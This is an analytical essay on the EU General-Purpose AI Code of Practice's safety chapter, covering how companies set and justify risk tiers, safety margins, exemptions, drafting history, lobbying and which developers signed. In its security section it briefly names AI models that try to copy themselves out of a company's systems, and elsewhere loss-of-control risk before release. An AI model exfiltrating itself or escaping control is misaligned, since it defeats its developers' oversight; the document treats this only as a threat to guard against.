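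The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to reach a decision, and justify why this keeps the risk acceptable. It must do this for each risk and for the model's overall risk. For example, if a model falls just short of the tier in all four areas, the company would have to explain why the combined risk is still acceptable. The Code gives no method for adding the risks together.

Finally, the company must apply a safety margin that allows for the model improving after the assessment, tests having understated its abilities, or someone getting around the safeguards. Suppose a company defines a tier by a model's ability to complete eight-hour hacking challenges, and its past tests have missed about a quarter of what users later got a model to do. It might treat the tier as reached when the model can complete six-hour challenges. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to be "appropriate" but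 sets no minimum size.

### Measure 4.2: proceeding or holding back

Under Measure 4.2, a company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, then before proceeding it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and run the assessment again.

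A company can still release a model that reaches a risk tier if its safeguards bring the risk back to an acceptable level, so the Code does not forbid any capability in itself. The company decides whether the risk is acceptable using criteria it wrote under Measure 4.1, and the strictness of Measure 4.2 depends on those criteria.

Measure 4.2 applies to development as well as release, so a company that found the risks unacceptable during training would have to stop and deal with them. This matters most for loss of control, because a model could cause harm inside the company before any customer had access. But the Act largely leaves out models a company uses only for its own research, which Papadatos calls a crucial gap.

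Some safety frameworks contain a "marginal-risk" clause, which allows a company to relax its requirements if a competitor has already released a dangerous model. Measure 4.2 contains no such exception, but a company could try to create one through its acceptance criteria by arguing that its model adds little to an existing risk. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories on 17 July 2026 that such clauses were for exceptional circumstances only and needed appropriate safeguards. This limits the practice but does not ban it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains the danger of judging risk against a baseline that keeps moving. If each company adds only a little to the risk its competitors have already created, the total can grow a great deal without any company exceeding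 its own limit.

### Measure 1.1: what the company must write down in advance

Commitment 1 requires the company to state and justify its acceptance criteria in its safety framework. Measure 1.1 adds three things that make the tiers more informative.

For each tier, the framework must describe the safeguards that the company would need once a model reaches it. This commitment turns a description of a capability into a full risk threshold. Measure 1.1 only requires a "high-level" description of the safeguards, so a company could comply with considerably less detail than METR's template gives. In the template, before releasing a model that reaches the cyber tier, the developer would check the identity of users who want advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use, and train the model to refuse harmful requests.

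In its framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state its assumptions. These forecasts give the AI Office advance warning. They also show how far away the company has placed its next tier, since a distant date from a fast-moving developer suggests that it either is very pessimistic about its progress or has set the tier very high.

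Measure 1.1 also requires the company to disclose whether, and by what process, outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed. If a developer consulted its home government before each major release, it would have to describe the arrangement in its framework. It would also have to state in its Model Report whether such input affected the decision on that particular model. The Code does not restrict this influence, but the AI Office would know about it.

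The company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies define acceptable risk in advance. In its view, companies choose the level themselves but cannot then freely adjust it as a release approaches.

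Measure 1.3 of the Code lets a company update its framework "as appropriate", and no clause forbids loosening a risk tier shortly before a launch. The company must record how and why it made the change in a changelog, and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of approving it. The new version must still be state-of-the-art. A company could therefore loosen a tier to let a model through without breaking the rule that tiers be defined in advance, though having to give its regulator a dated explanation may deter it.

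The company must reassess the whole framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. A serious incident could be such a reason. The assessment covers any times the company failed to follow the framework, and whether the framework suits the models the company expects to have over the next year.

### Safeguards and the Model Report

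Commitment 5 lets the company choose its own safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour. The Code lists options such as filtering the training data, blocking dangerous requests and giving access to vetted users first. The chosen safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them, including by retraining the model. A company that plans to let anyone download its model has to take that into account, because a filter on the company's own servers has no effect on copies run elsewhere.

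Commitment 7 requires the company to justify in detail, in its Model Report, why the risks are acceptable. The justification must include the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The report must also contain the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself.

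The company must give the AI Office the report by the time it releases the model. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can be up to 15 business days late, but the company must still supply the justification without delay. It must update the report when something materially undermines the justification, and at least every six months for its most capable models unless one of a few exceptions applies.

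### Security comes closest to a fixed level

Commitment 6, which covers protecting the model itself from theft, is much more specific. The company must set a "security goal" that names the attackers its defences should withstand. These must include "non-state external threats", which the glossary defines as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company. Under the glossary, anything listed after the word "including" is a minimum, so a company cannot choose weaker attackers.

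A company must also plan for insiders, including disgruntled employees, spies and AI models that try to copy themselves out of its systems. An appendix lists defences such as encryption with at least 256-bit security, isolated environments for running models, and a check at least every six months on who has access to unreleased models. A company can replace a listed defence with another that achieves the same objective, if it explains the substitution in its Model Report. It can also phase in the defences as the model becomes more capable.

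This floor sets how strong a safeguard must be, whereas an ordinary risk threshold sets how capable a model must be before the company needs the safeguard. In practice the floor works much like a threshold, because the company must protect every covered model against the minimum attacker unless the model qualifies for an exemption. The company still has to decide when a model is valuable enough to attract a state's intelligence service, which can spend far more than EUR 1 million. The Code covers that case only by requiring the security goal to include "other expected threat actors" in light of what the model can do.

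For the four specified risks, the Code sets no limit in hacking hours, expected deaths or percentage points of risk that the AI Office could hold a developer to. Papadatos contrasts the Code with American aviation rules, which limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. A regulator can therefore tell an aircraft manufacturer that its design misses the target.

### What "appropriate" and "state of the art" require

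Where the Code sets no fixed level, it relies on general terms. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the drafters cut detail on frameworks from the final version and gave more weight to principles, perhaps hoping that companies would reach their own consensus. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for giving companies too little guidance on turning its requirements into a working system.

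The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as the processes, measures and methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best available at a given time. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". A measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether it is best practice, state of the art or something newer.

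Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art framework, which includes the risk tiers. Read literally, this means each company must do better than what its peers already accept as best. If one developer adopted stricter tiers and the others came to regard them as best practice, all of them would have to go further, and the requirement would keep rising. The group is small enough for one company to make a difference. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs say they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it.

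A company that wanted to keep a laxer tier could reasonably reply that the glossary's definition of best practice covers processes, measures, methodologies, methods and techniques, and that the amount of risk a company will tolerate is not obviously any of these. Measure 4.1 also requires only "appropriate" tiers, while the measures on testing, risk modelling and risk estimation each require at least the state of the art. A lawyer would probably treat the different wording as deliberate. The company could add that a stricter tier is not always better, since the Code's introductory recitals call for measures proportionate to the risk and encourage methods that preserve useful abilities, such as help with biomedical research.

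The AI Office could answer with another passage from the recitals, in which signatories accept that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, except where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Signatories also agree to interpret the whole chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. That would make it hard to defend a tier that complied with the wording but left an obvious danger uncovered.

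The European Commission has already interpreted another part of the chapter in this way. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, related law, the purpose of the rule, and general principles such as proportionality. It also compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist. The report does not apply this approach to "appropriate systemic risk tiers", but doing so could give the phrase much more content, especially if the comparison included industries that set numerical limits.

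The requirement is more likely to lead companies to adopt the best peer's testing methods than the strictest peer's tiers. If one developer finds a way to get substantially better performance from a model in testing, the others have to match it. Better testing can in effect lower a threshold. A model that solves five-hour hacking challenges with ordinary tools might solve nine-hour ones with better tools, and so cross an eight-hour tier that the company would otherwise have thought it was well below.

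The Code still leaves companies plenty of room to differ. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that their results are difficult to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats vary. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, adds that providers do not have to disclose some of their most important choices as choices, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. A framework can also have a section for everything in the Code and still fall short of its standard. METR (2025) stated in a November revision of its own template that it did not believe the document was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

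### Lighter duties for less dangerous models

Two exemptions reduce the burden for models that add little risk. The broader one covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which can be the company's own earlier model or another company's. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the full assessment, and the company must know enough about it to make the comparison.

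To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different scenario for harm, score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and have no other known feature that would materially increase the risk. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model might qualify for biological weapons but not for cyber offence. For each risk on which it qualifies, the company does not need outside evaluators, before or after release. If the model qualifies on every risk, the company is also exempt from the six-monthly updates for that model. The company still has to define tiers and decide whether the risks are acceptable.

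A model on sale before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference even though it never went through the Code's assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. Small differences might also add up over several generations, because a company could argue that each model is close enough to the last and then use it as the reference for the next. The AI Office could reply that a model that skipped parts of the assessment did not complete it and so cannot be a reference, but the appendix is not explicit on this point.

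Under the simpler security exemption, Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing a model weaker than a free alternative. The cut-off therefore rises whenever a developer anywhere releases a stronger open model, and the EU does not control when that happens. The Code doesn't explain how to compare two models with different strengths. A model that is weaker than an open one at most tasks but better at virology might be worth stealing.

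### A strict and a lax cyber tier compared

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, show how much these clauses constrain a company in practice. They are about to release equally capable models. With the best available tools, each model solves half of a set of hacking challenges that would take a median human expert 12 hours.

Alder has two risk tiers. A model reaches the lower tier if it solves half the challenges that take an expert eight hours, and the higher tier if it solves half of those that take 40 hours. At the lower tier, Alder checks the identity of users who want advanced hacking help and blocks harmful requests from everyone else. At the higher tier, it would not release the model to the public. As a safety margin, Alder treats the tiers as reached at four and 20 hours, half the stated times. Its new model has reached the lower tier but solves fewer than half of the 20-hour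 challenges, so Alder releases it with the lower tier's safeguards.

Birch has a single tier, which a model reaches if it can shut down a full-scale replica of a national power grid's control network, without human help, in nine out of ten attempts. Birch has built the replica, and its new model has never succeeded. As a safety margin, Birch lowers the required success rate to five in ten. It promises "enhanced monitoring" for any model that reaches the tier, and releases the new model with no special safeguards.

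| Requirement | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Tier based on capabilities | Met: length of hacking challenges | Met: success against the replica |
| Measurable | Met | Met, because the replica exists |
| At least one tier not reached | Met by the 40-hour tier | Met by its only tier |
| Safeguards for each tier | Specific | Vague, but a high-level description is enough |
| Forecast of the next tier | Next year | In six years |
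| Safety margin | Halves the time, which brings the lower tier down to four hours | Lowers the success rate, which changes nothing for a model that always fails |
| Release only if risks are acceptable | Met, with safeguards | Met under Birch's own criteria |

Birch can argue that it meets each requirement. The safety margin makes little difference when the tier is so distant, and Measure 4.2 adds nothing because Birch has already found the risk acceptable. The AI Office would have to rely on other parts of the Code.

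Its best argument is that the tier is not "appropriate" for cyber offence as the Code defines it, which includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people. Birch tests only whether a model can defeat one of the hardest targets on its own, so a model could enable hundreds of amateurs to extort money from hospitals without reaching the tier.

The duty to justify the tier creates a second difficulty for Birch, because it must estimate the probability and severity of cyber offence in general, including attacks on hospitals. If its estimate is "likely" and "severe", it cannot easily explain why a tier that leaves out such attacks keeps the risk acceptable. Birch has to use state-of-the-art methods, and its Model Report must include the 12-hour result and any available reports from its outside evaluators. If it chose milder words, the AI Office would have the evidence to question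 them.

The AI Office can also invoke the requirement for a state-of-the-art framework. Even if it cannot insist that Birch adopt Alder's level, it can object that Birch's method of setting tiers is behind the field because it covers only one route to harm. If criminals later used the model in a serious attack, Birch would probably have to reassess its framework and update the Model Report, but only after the harm had happened.

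But suppose Birch responds to these objections by dropping the replica and adopting Alder's challenges, tools and safety margin, with a single tier at 40 hours. It argues that below this level defenders gain as much as attackers, because they can use the same models to find and repair flaws. The Code lists the balance between offence and defence as a factor to consider. Birch's tier now addresses the right risk, its tests are as good as Alder's, and its justification is at least plausible. The AI Office could still dispute the evidence about defenders, but no clause in the Code makes eight hours right and 40 hours wrong. Alder would sell its model with identity checks and filters, Birch would sell an equally capable model without them, and each could reasonably claim to have followed Measure 4.1.

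## Why does the Code let companies set the level themselves?

An earlier draft of the Code would have made it harder for Alder and Birch to choose such different tiers. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, would have had companies define their tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible, and follow any AI Office guidance on what level of risk was unacceptable. Measure 4.1 of the final text contains neither provision. The drafters said they favoured flexibility partly because measurement methods are immature, a code has a limited legal role and AI changes quickly. Companies lobbied hard against other parts of the draft, but the public documents don't show that lobbying caused this change.

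### How the experts wrote the Code

The AI Office appointed the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code. It selected them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests at stake. According to the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), their work began in October 2024. One working group handled transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three, led by nine of the thirteen experts, covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance for models with systemic risk. One of the nine, Markus Anderljung, co-wrote the 2022 study of AI and the Brussels effect.

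The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (CSIS, *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*), the second five weeks later, and the third in March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July, more than two months after the AI Act's deadline.

The first round had nearly 1,400 participants, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament. The experts received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. They also met member states and members of the Parliament.

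Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, more than ten according to *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), a talk by the founder of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks. An article in Tech Policy Press alleged that the leading American companies also had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. In June 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that campaign groups were about to complain to the European Ombudsman about alleged conflicts of interest at the consultancies supporting the drafting. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), other participants praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow easily.

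### What changed between the drafts

The first draft listed six mandatory risks: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The second listed five, because the drafters moved automated research into the entry on loss of human oversight. They also narrowed the entry on manipulation to large-scale, harmful campaigns, such as election interference. In the first draft, it had also covered misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge".

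The third draft dropped discrimination from the mandatory list of risks and let companies choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights. The final text also leaves discrimination off its list of four specified risks, but it requires companies to consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks. Companies still decide whether any such risk qualifies.

No draft set a level of acceptable risk. The first draft would have required each company to define tiers of severity, including one at which the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". In the same draft, the drafters asked readers what the tiers should be and whether a consensus was forming. The second draft added the common scale and the reference to AI Office guidance. Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies would have compared a model's risks with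 their own "pre-defined" acceptance criteria.

The rules on what happens after that comparison became stricter in some respects. Under the first draft, a company whose model failed its conditions for release could still have proceeded by presenting a cost-benefit analysis. Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the final *Safety & Security Chapter* do not include that option. The third draft committed companies to using the comparison "to inform" the decision to proceed, whereas the final text allows a company to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

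Under the first draft, each company would also have stated when a release needed input or authorisation from outsiders, "including relevant government actors such as the AI Office". In the final version, a company only has to disclose whether outsiders influence its decisions.

Every draft of the Code included outside evaluation. The first called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", possibly by the AI Office. The third required an independent assessment before release unless the model was sufficiently safe, and the final text keeps this requirement, with exceptions. The final text also requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning.

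The number of commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final text, but much of the drop came from reorganisation. For example, the third draft had separate commitments on assessing risk throughout a model's life, checking that the framework was adequate, and notifying the AI Office. The final text includes these duties as measures under other commitments.

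### Who asked for what

Model providers set out their shared demands in a confidential *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which is now in the German parliament's lobby register. They objected that parts of the second draft went beyond the AI Act and that its reporting duties took up resources without improving safety. The table compares some of their requests with the final text.

| Request from providers | Final text |
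|---|---|
| Remove large-scale discrimination from the mandatory risks | It is not one of the four specified risks |
| Drop the regular assessment of whether a company follows its framework, or at least make it yearly | Companies must do it at least every 12 months |
| Make outside assessment optional | It is mandatory, with exceptions |
| Let outside evaluators use a model only through an API, a remote connection to the company's servers | An API is one of several permitted methods |
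| Stop outside evaluators from publishing their results | After release, a company can normally delay publication by 30 business days at most |
| Delete two detailed measures on protecting models from theft | Companies must still meet a minimum standard of protection |

The providers got some of what they wanted and lost on several points they considered important. They had called deep access for outside evaluators a "red line". But *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of specialists, found that more than 60 per cent supported independent audits before release for each of four areas of risk.

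The providers may not have caused a change even where the final text matches their request. On discrimination, their paper cites a question the chairs had asked in the feedback form, so the chairs were already considering removing that risk. The providers argued that discrimination depends mostly on how a customer uses a model and is hard to measure in the model alone. The chairs may have found this convincing or reached the same view independently.

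The paper does not mention risk tiers or the common scale, but it objects to companies committing themselves to AI Office guidance that does not exist yet. The second draft's clause on the unacceptable level of risk was such a commitment. This is the closest link in the public documents between the lobbying and leaving the level to companies. The link is weak because the final text still requires the chapter to be interpreted in accordance with AI Office guidance. Individual companies may have said more in private. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes another confidential paper, in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

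In April, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU had also written to the European Commission to oppose the Code. It also described a report in which two campaign groups concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules. Privileged access gives companies an opportunity to change a text, but it does not show which changes they obtained. The Commission's own priorities were also shifting towards competitiveness and simpler rules, as Marcelin and Apraxine describe. That shift could have led to a shorter and more flexible Code without any pressure from Washington or the companies.

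Civil society groups and lawmakers pushed in the other direction. In March 2025, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) protested that the third draft had downgraded risks to fundamental rights, along with child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) argued that the AI Act defines systemic risk to include effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole, and that a code may not narrow what legislators agreed. The eight signatories had negotiated the Act for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states.

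The final text, which came four months later, has a broader process for identifying risks. This partly meets these demands, but the timing alone does not show that the letters caused the change. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president to whom both letters were addressed, said that AI stakeholders had co-designed the Code and that it was "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Her statement is too general to show whether any one group brought about the change.

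According to the news site Pulse Z, a group of critics including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to the drafters asking for mandatory independent checks and clear levels beyond which a model would be too dangerous to use. The final text largely includes the checks but not the levels.

### What companies were already doing

The drafters said they drew on industry best practice and providers' experience. Much of the Code therefore resembles what some companies already did, and a framework that matches the Code may not have resulted from it.

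*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling et al., 2025) looks for such precedents by comparing the Code's third draft with what more than a dozen developers had published, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For each measure in the draft's 16 commitments, it collects relevant passages from safety frameworks, reports on individual models and similar sources. For most measures, it finds passages from at least five companies.

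The study shows that the draft's main ideas were already familiar to the industry. It does not assess legal compliance, and a relevant passage does not prove that a company does what it wrote. The method also cannot show whether companies' thresholds are equally strict. For example, OpenAI's promise to act on "meaningful" help with weapons and Google DeepMind's reference to harm "at severe scale" are both precedents for defining a tier, even if one company would act much earlier than the other.

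After reviewing the final text, Campos similarly thought that its rules on acceptance changed little about what companies were already doing. The main change he saw in those rules was the requirement that tiers be measurable. Some companies had published precise figures for particular tests, but none had systematically announced in advance that it would stop at a given score. He also read Measure 4.2 as ruling out a provision in Anthropic's policy at the time that let the company use temporary safeguards if a model reached a threshold before the permanent ones were ready.

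Campos expected larger changes elsewhere. Like Papadatos, he pointed to gaps in the risks companies covered and a lack of published estimates of harm. He said companies other than Meta had almost never published the scenarios behind their thresholds. Without a scenario, an outsider cannot easily argue that a threshold is too high, because it is unclear what the threshold is meant to prevent. Some companies had also released models well before their safety reports, and Campos gave Google's Gemini 2.5 as an example.

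Campos thought the Code also went beyond existing practice on security. Ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for such models so that it no longer covered some insider threats, explaining that its view of the risk had changed. Campos suspected that the original standard had also proved harder to meet than the company expected. The Code requires protection against insiders, so a signatory cannot leave them out. Campos is not a neutral observer, since his organisation advises companies and had long argued for this style of risk management, but his examples concern public documents that others can check.

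### The drafters' reasons for flexibility

The drafters explained their approach in introductions, recitals and notes across the four versions. In the first draft, in November 2024, they asked about an emerging consensus, which suggests that they did not know of an accepted set of tiers to adopt. The recitals of the final chapter still describe finding the best safety methods as "an evolving challenge".

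The Code's treatment of security supports this explanation. The third draft required companies to meet at least "RAND SL3", the third of five levels of protection defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The final text no longer names RAND, but it specifies the people, time and money of the attacker that companies must at least be able to withstand. The drafters were willing to set a level for security, where an outside body had already published a scale, but no comparable scale existed for how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

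Estimates of risk are also very uncertain. As an example of what the Code might produce, Campos imagined a company estimating a 1 to 10 per cent chance that someone would use its model to kill more than a thousand people. If the Code had set a 5 per cent limit, that estimate would not show whether the model met it. The company could argue for a figure near the bottom of the range and the AI Office for one near the top, and neither would have the data to settle the disagreement.

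A second reason is proportionality. The AI Act requires a code's measures to be proportionate to the risks, which the drafters took to mean suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome. The second draft said that a state-of-the-art framework need not be the "most conservative", so the drafters did not intend every company to adopt the strictest company's approach. They also wanted the rules to reflect differences in how companies release their models. A model that anyone can download may need a stricter threshold than one behind a company's filters, because its developer cannot add safeguards later. This is a good argument against one rule for every kind of release, but it does not justify letting two companies that sell equally capable models in the same way set very different thresholds.

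The Code is voluntary, which also limited what the drafters could do. In a note printed in the second draft, the AI Office said that systemic risk must have the same meaning for all providers, including those that do not sign. It suggested that the list of risks might therefore belong in official guidelines. The same reasoning applies to a level of acceptable risk, which would make little sense if it bound only the companies that signed. Companies could also have refused to sign a Code with a strict limit. The drafters may have considered this, but they did not publish it as a reason.

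Finally, the drafters wanted a text that would not quickly become outdated. They planned to refer to sources that change over time, such as incident databases, technical standards and AI Office guidance. After the Code's publication, the safety chapter's chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A test score written into the Code in July 2025 might well have been useless by the end of 2026. Under the second draft, however, the AI Office could have set the level in guidance and revised it as models improved. Fast change is therefore a much better reason to keep numbers out of the Code than to let companies set them.

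### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will have had no say in its release. Critics of the drafting process thought this made the rules a public matter. Tech Policy Press argued that companies could not set the rules alone, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said the Code had to reflect the interests of people "using and subject to AI products". The recitals of the final text recognise the importance of involving civil society and lay representatives, and companies may use surveys or community consultations to gather information. But they do not have to ask anyone outside the company whether a given risk is worth taking.

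The difficulty of measuring risk only partly answers this objection. Developers have much of the information needed for the technical problem of estimating how likely a model is to contribute to a mass killing. But deciding what probability is tolerable is a value judgement. Developers have no special expertise in making it, and they have a financial interest in a lenient answer. Public authorities could make that judgement before risk can be estimated reliably, for example by declaring that no model may add more than a stated chance of a thousand deaths a year. Until estimates improve, however, a regulator could not reliably tell whether a model complied, and a company could appear to meet the limit by choosing favourable assumptions.

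Defenders of the Code can reply that it leaves companies with less freedom than they had before. Companies used to be able to choose a threshold without explaining it, but signatories have to justify their choice to the AI Office with scenarios and estimates of harm. Campos considered these estimates extremely valuable for governments, even if the public never sees them. He also argued that the Code's structure makes it harder to exploit, because each detailed measure serves a general commitment to keep risks acceptable. That protection is weaker for thresholds than for testing or security, since a company's own criteria determine what counts as acceptable.

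Writing a number into the Code would also have raised a democratic objection, because thirteen unelected experts would have decided how much catastrophic risk Europeans should bear. The lawmakers' letter to the Commission cites rulings of the EU's highest court that only the legislature may adopt the essential rules on a subject. Benifei and his co-signatories used this principle to defend fundamental rights, but a limit on catastrophic risk could also count as an essential rule. If so, the Parliament and the member states would have to set the limit, and the Act they adopted in 2024 does not contain one.

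## Which developers signed, which refused, and what does signing change?

Most of the leading American developers and France's Mistral AI have signed the Code. Meta refused, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and no large Chinese developer is on the public list of signatories. The AI Act places the same duties on signatories and non-signatories, but a company that refuses to sign has to show in a different way that it fulfils them.

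### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported that the first list of signatories, from 1 August 2025, had 26 companies. On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI. No later change appears to have become public by early December 2026.

In April 2026, the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By August, eight little-known organisations, including Lawise and Humane Technology, had disappeared from the list, and AI Studio Delta had joined it. The reason is unclear. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the Commission names only those that agree to be named. None of the eight is known for training very large models, so their absence has little bearing on risk thresholds.

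The total number of signatories also overstates how many companies have to define systemic risk tiers, because the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Commission's list does not show which signatories have such a model, but public estimates of training compute, such as Epoch AI's, give a rough indication.

| Developer | Position on 9 September 2026 | Model above 10^25 FLOP, by public estimates |
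|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed the whole Code | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed the whole Code | Unclear |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Yes |
| 15 others, including Aleph Alpha, Cohere and IBM | Signed the whole Code | None known |
| Meta | Refused | Yes |
| ByteDance, Huawei | Not on the list | Yes |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Not on the list | Unclear |

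The chapter therefore binds between five and seven of the 22 signatories in practice, unless one of the others has trained a larger model than outsiders realise. A developer of smaller models can volunteer to follow the chapter, but must then specify which of its models the chapter will cover. For a company such as Aleph Alpha, signing mainly brings duties on transparency and copyright.

Nearly all Western developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code, but several other developers in Epoch's count, including ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco, are not on the Commission's list of signatories. Some may not offer their largest models in the EU, and so would have no reason to sign.

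### Why companies signed

Mistral was the first leading developer to commit to the Code, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported that Mistral and other European companies had recently asked the EU to delay the underlying law, the AI Act, by two years, and that the Commission declined. Mistral does not appear to have published a detailed explanation of its decision to sign.

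OpenAI followed on 11 July 2025, the day after the Code came out, on condition that the EU's AI Board approved the text. In its announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, the company described EU countries as among its top markets for subscribers, developers and business customers, and promoted its plans for European data centres and partnerships with governments. Its main reservation was that compliance had to be simple for European start-ups. OpenAI also said that signing "reinforces" safety measures it already had, and pointed to its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in 2023 and had updated three months earlier.

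Anthropic similarly described the safety frameworks that the Code requires as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It supported the Code for making companies document how they identify, assess and reduce risks. It had a reservation about flexibility, because the industry is still working out how to assess the risks the Code lists. As an example of useful flexibility, Anthropic cited its recent removal of some insider threats from its security standard, although the Code it was agreeing to requires protection against insiders.

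Google was the most critical of the companies that signed the whole Code. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said the final text was better than the early drafts but might still slow the development and release of AI in Europe. It was particularly concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign but still needed to read the documents, and he welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*).

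No company said in these statements that it would have to make a risk threshold stricter. OpenAI and Anthropic present the Code as close to their existing practice, and Google's objections concern delay, disclosure and copyright. The companies wanted credit for their earlier work, so their public announcements may understate the changes they expected to make. But a company that thought Measure 4.1 might block a planned release would have had good reason to list it among its reservations.

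xAI's partial signature points the same way. The company said it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter, but called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach, according to Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI*. It therefore accepted the chapter that requires risk tiers and rejected the two that deal with documentation and copyright. xAI has to show that it meets the Act's duties on those two subjects in another way.

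### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025). He argued that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", but he did not name those measures. He also said that Meta shared the concerns of 45 European companies, which feared that the rules would hold back advanced models in Europe and the businesses that build on them.

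In 2026 Meta signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Meta therefore probably objects to the content of the general-purpose Code, or to the burden of following it, and not to voluntary codes in general.

Readers can check the claim that the Code goes too far against Article 55 of the Act, the basis for the safety and security chapter. The article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. Developers must mitigate risks from a model's development as well as its release and use.

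Five of the chapter's ten commitments follow these duties closely. They cover identifying risks, analysing them, adding safeguards, securing the model and reporting incidents. The Code is much more specific than the Act on each subject because a code of practice is meant to explain how to fulfil general duties.

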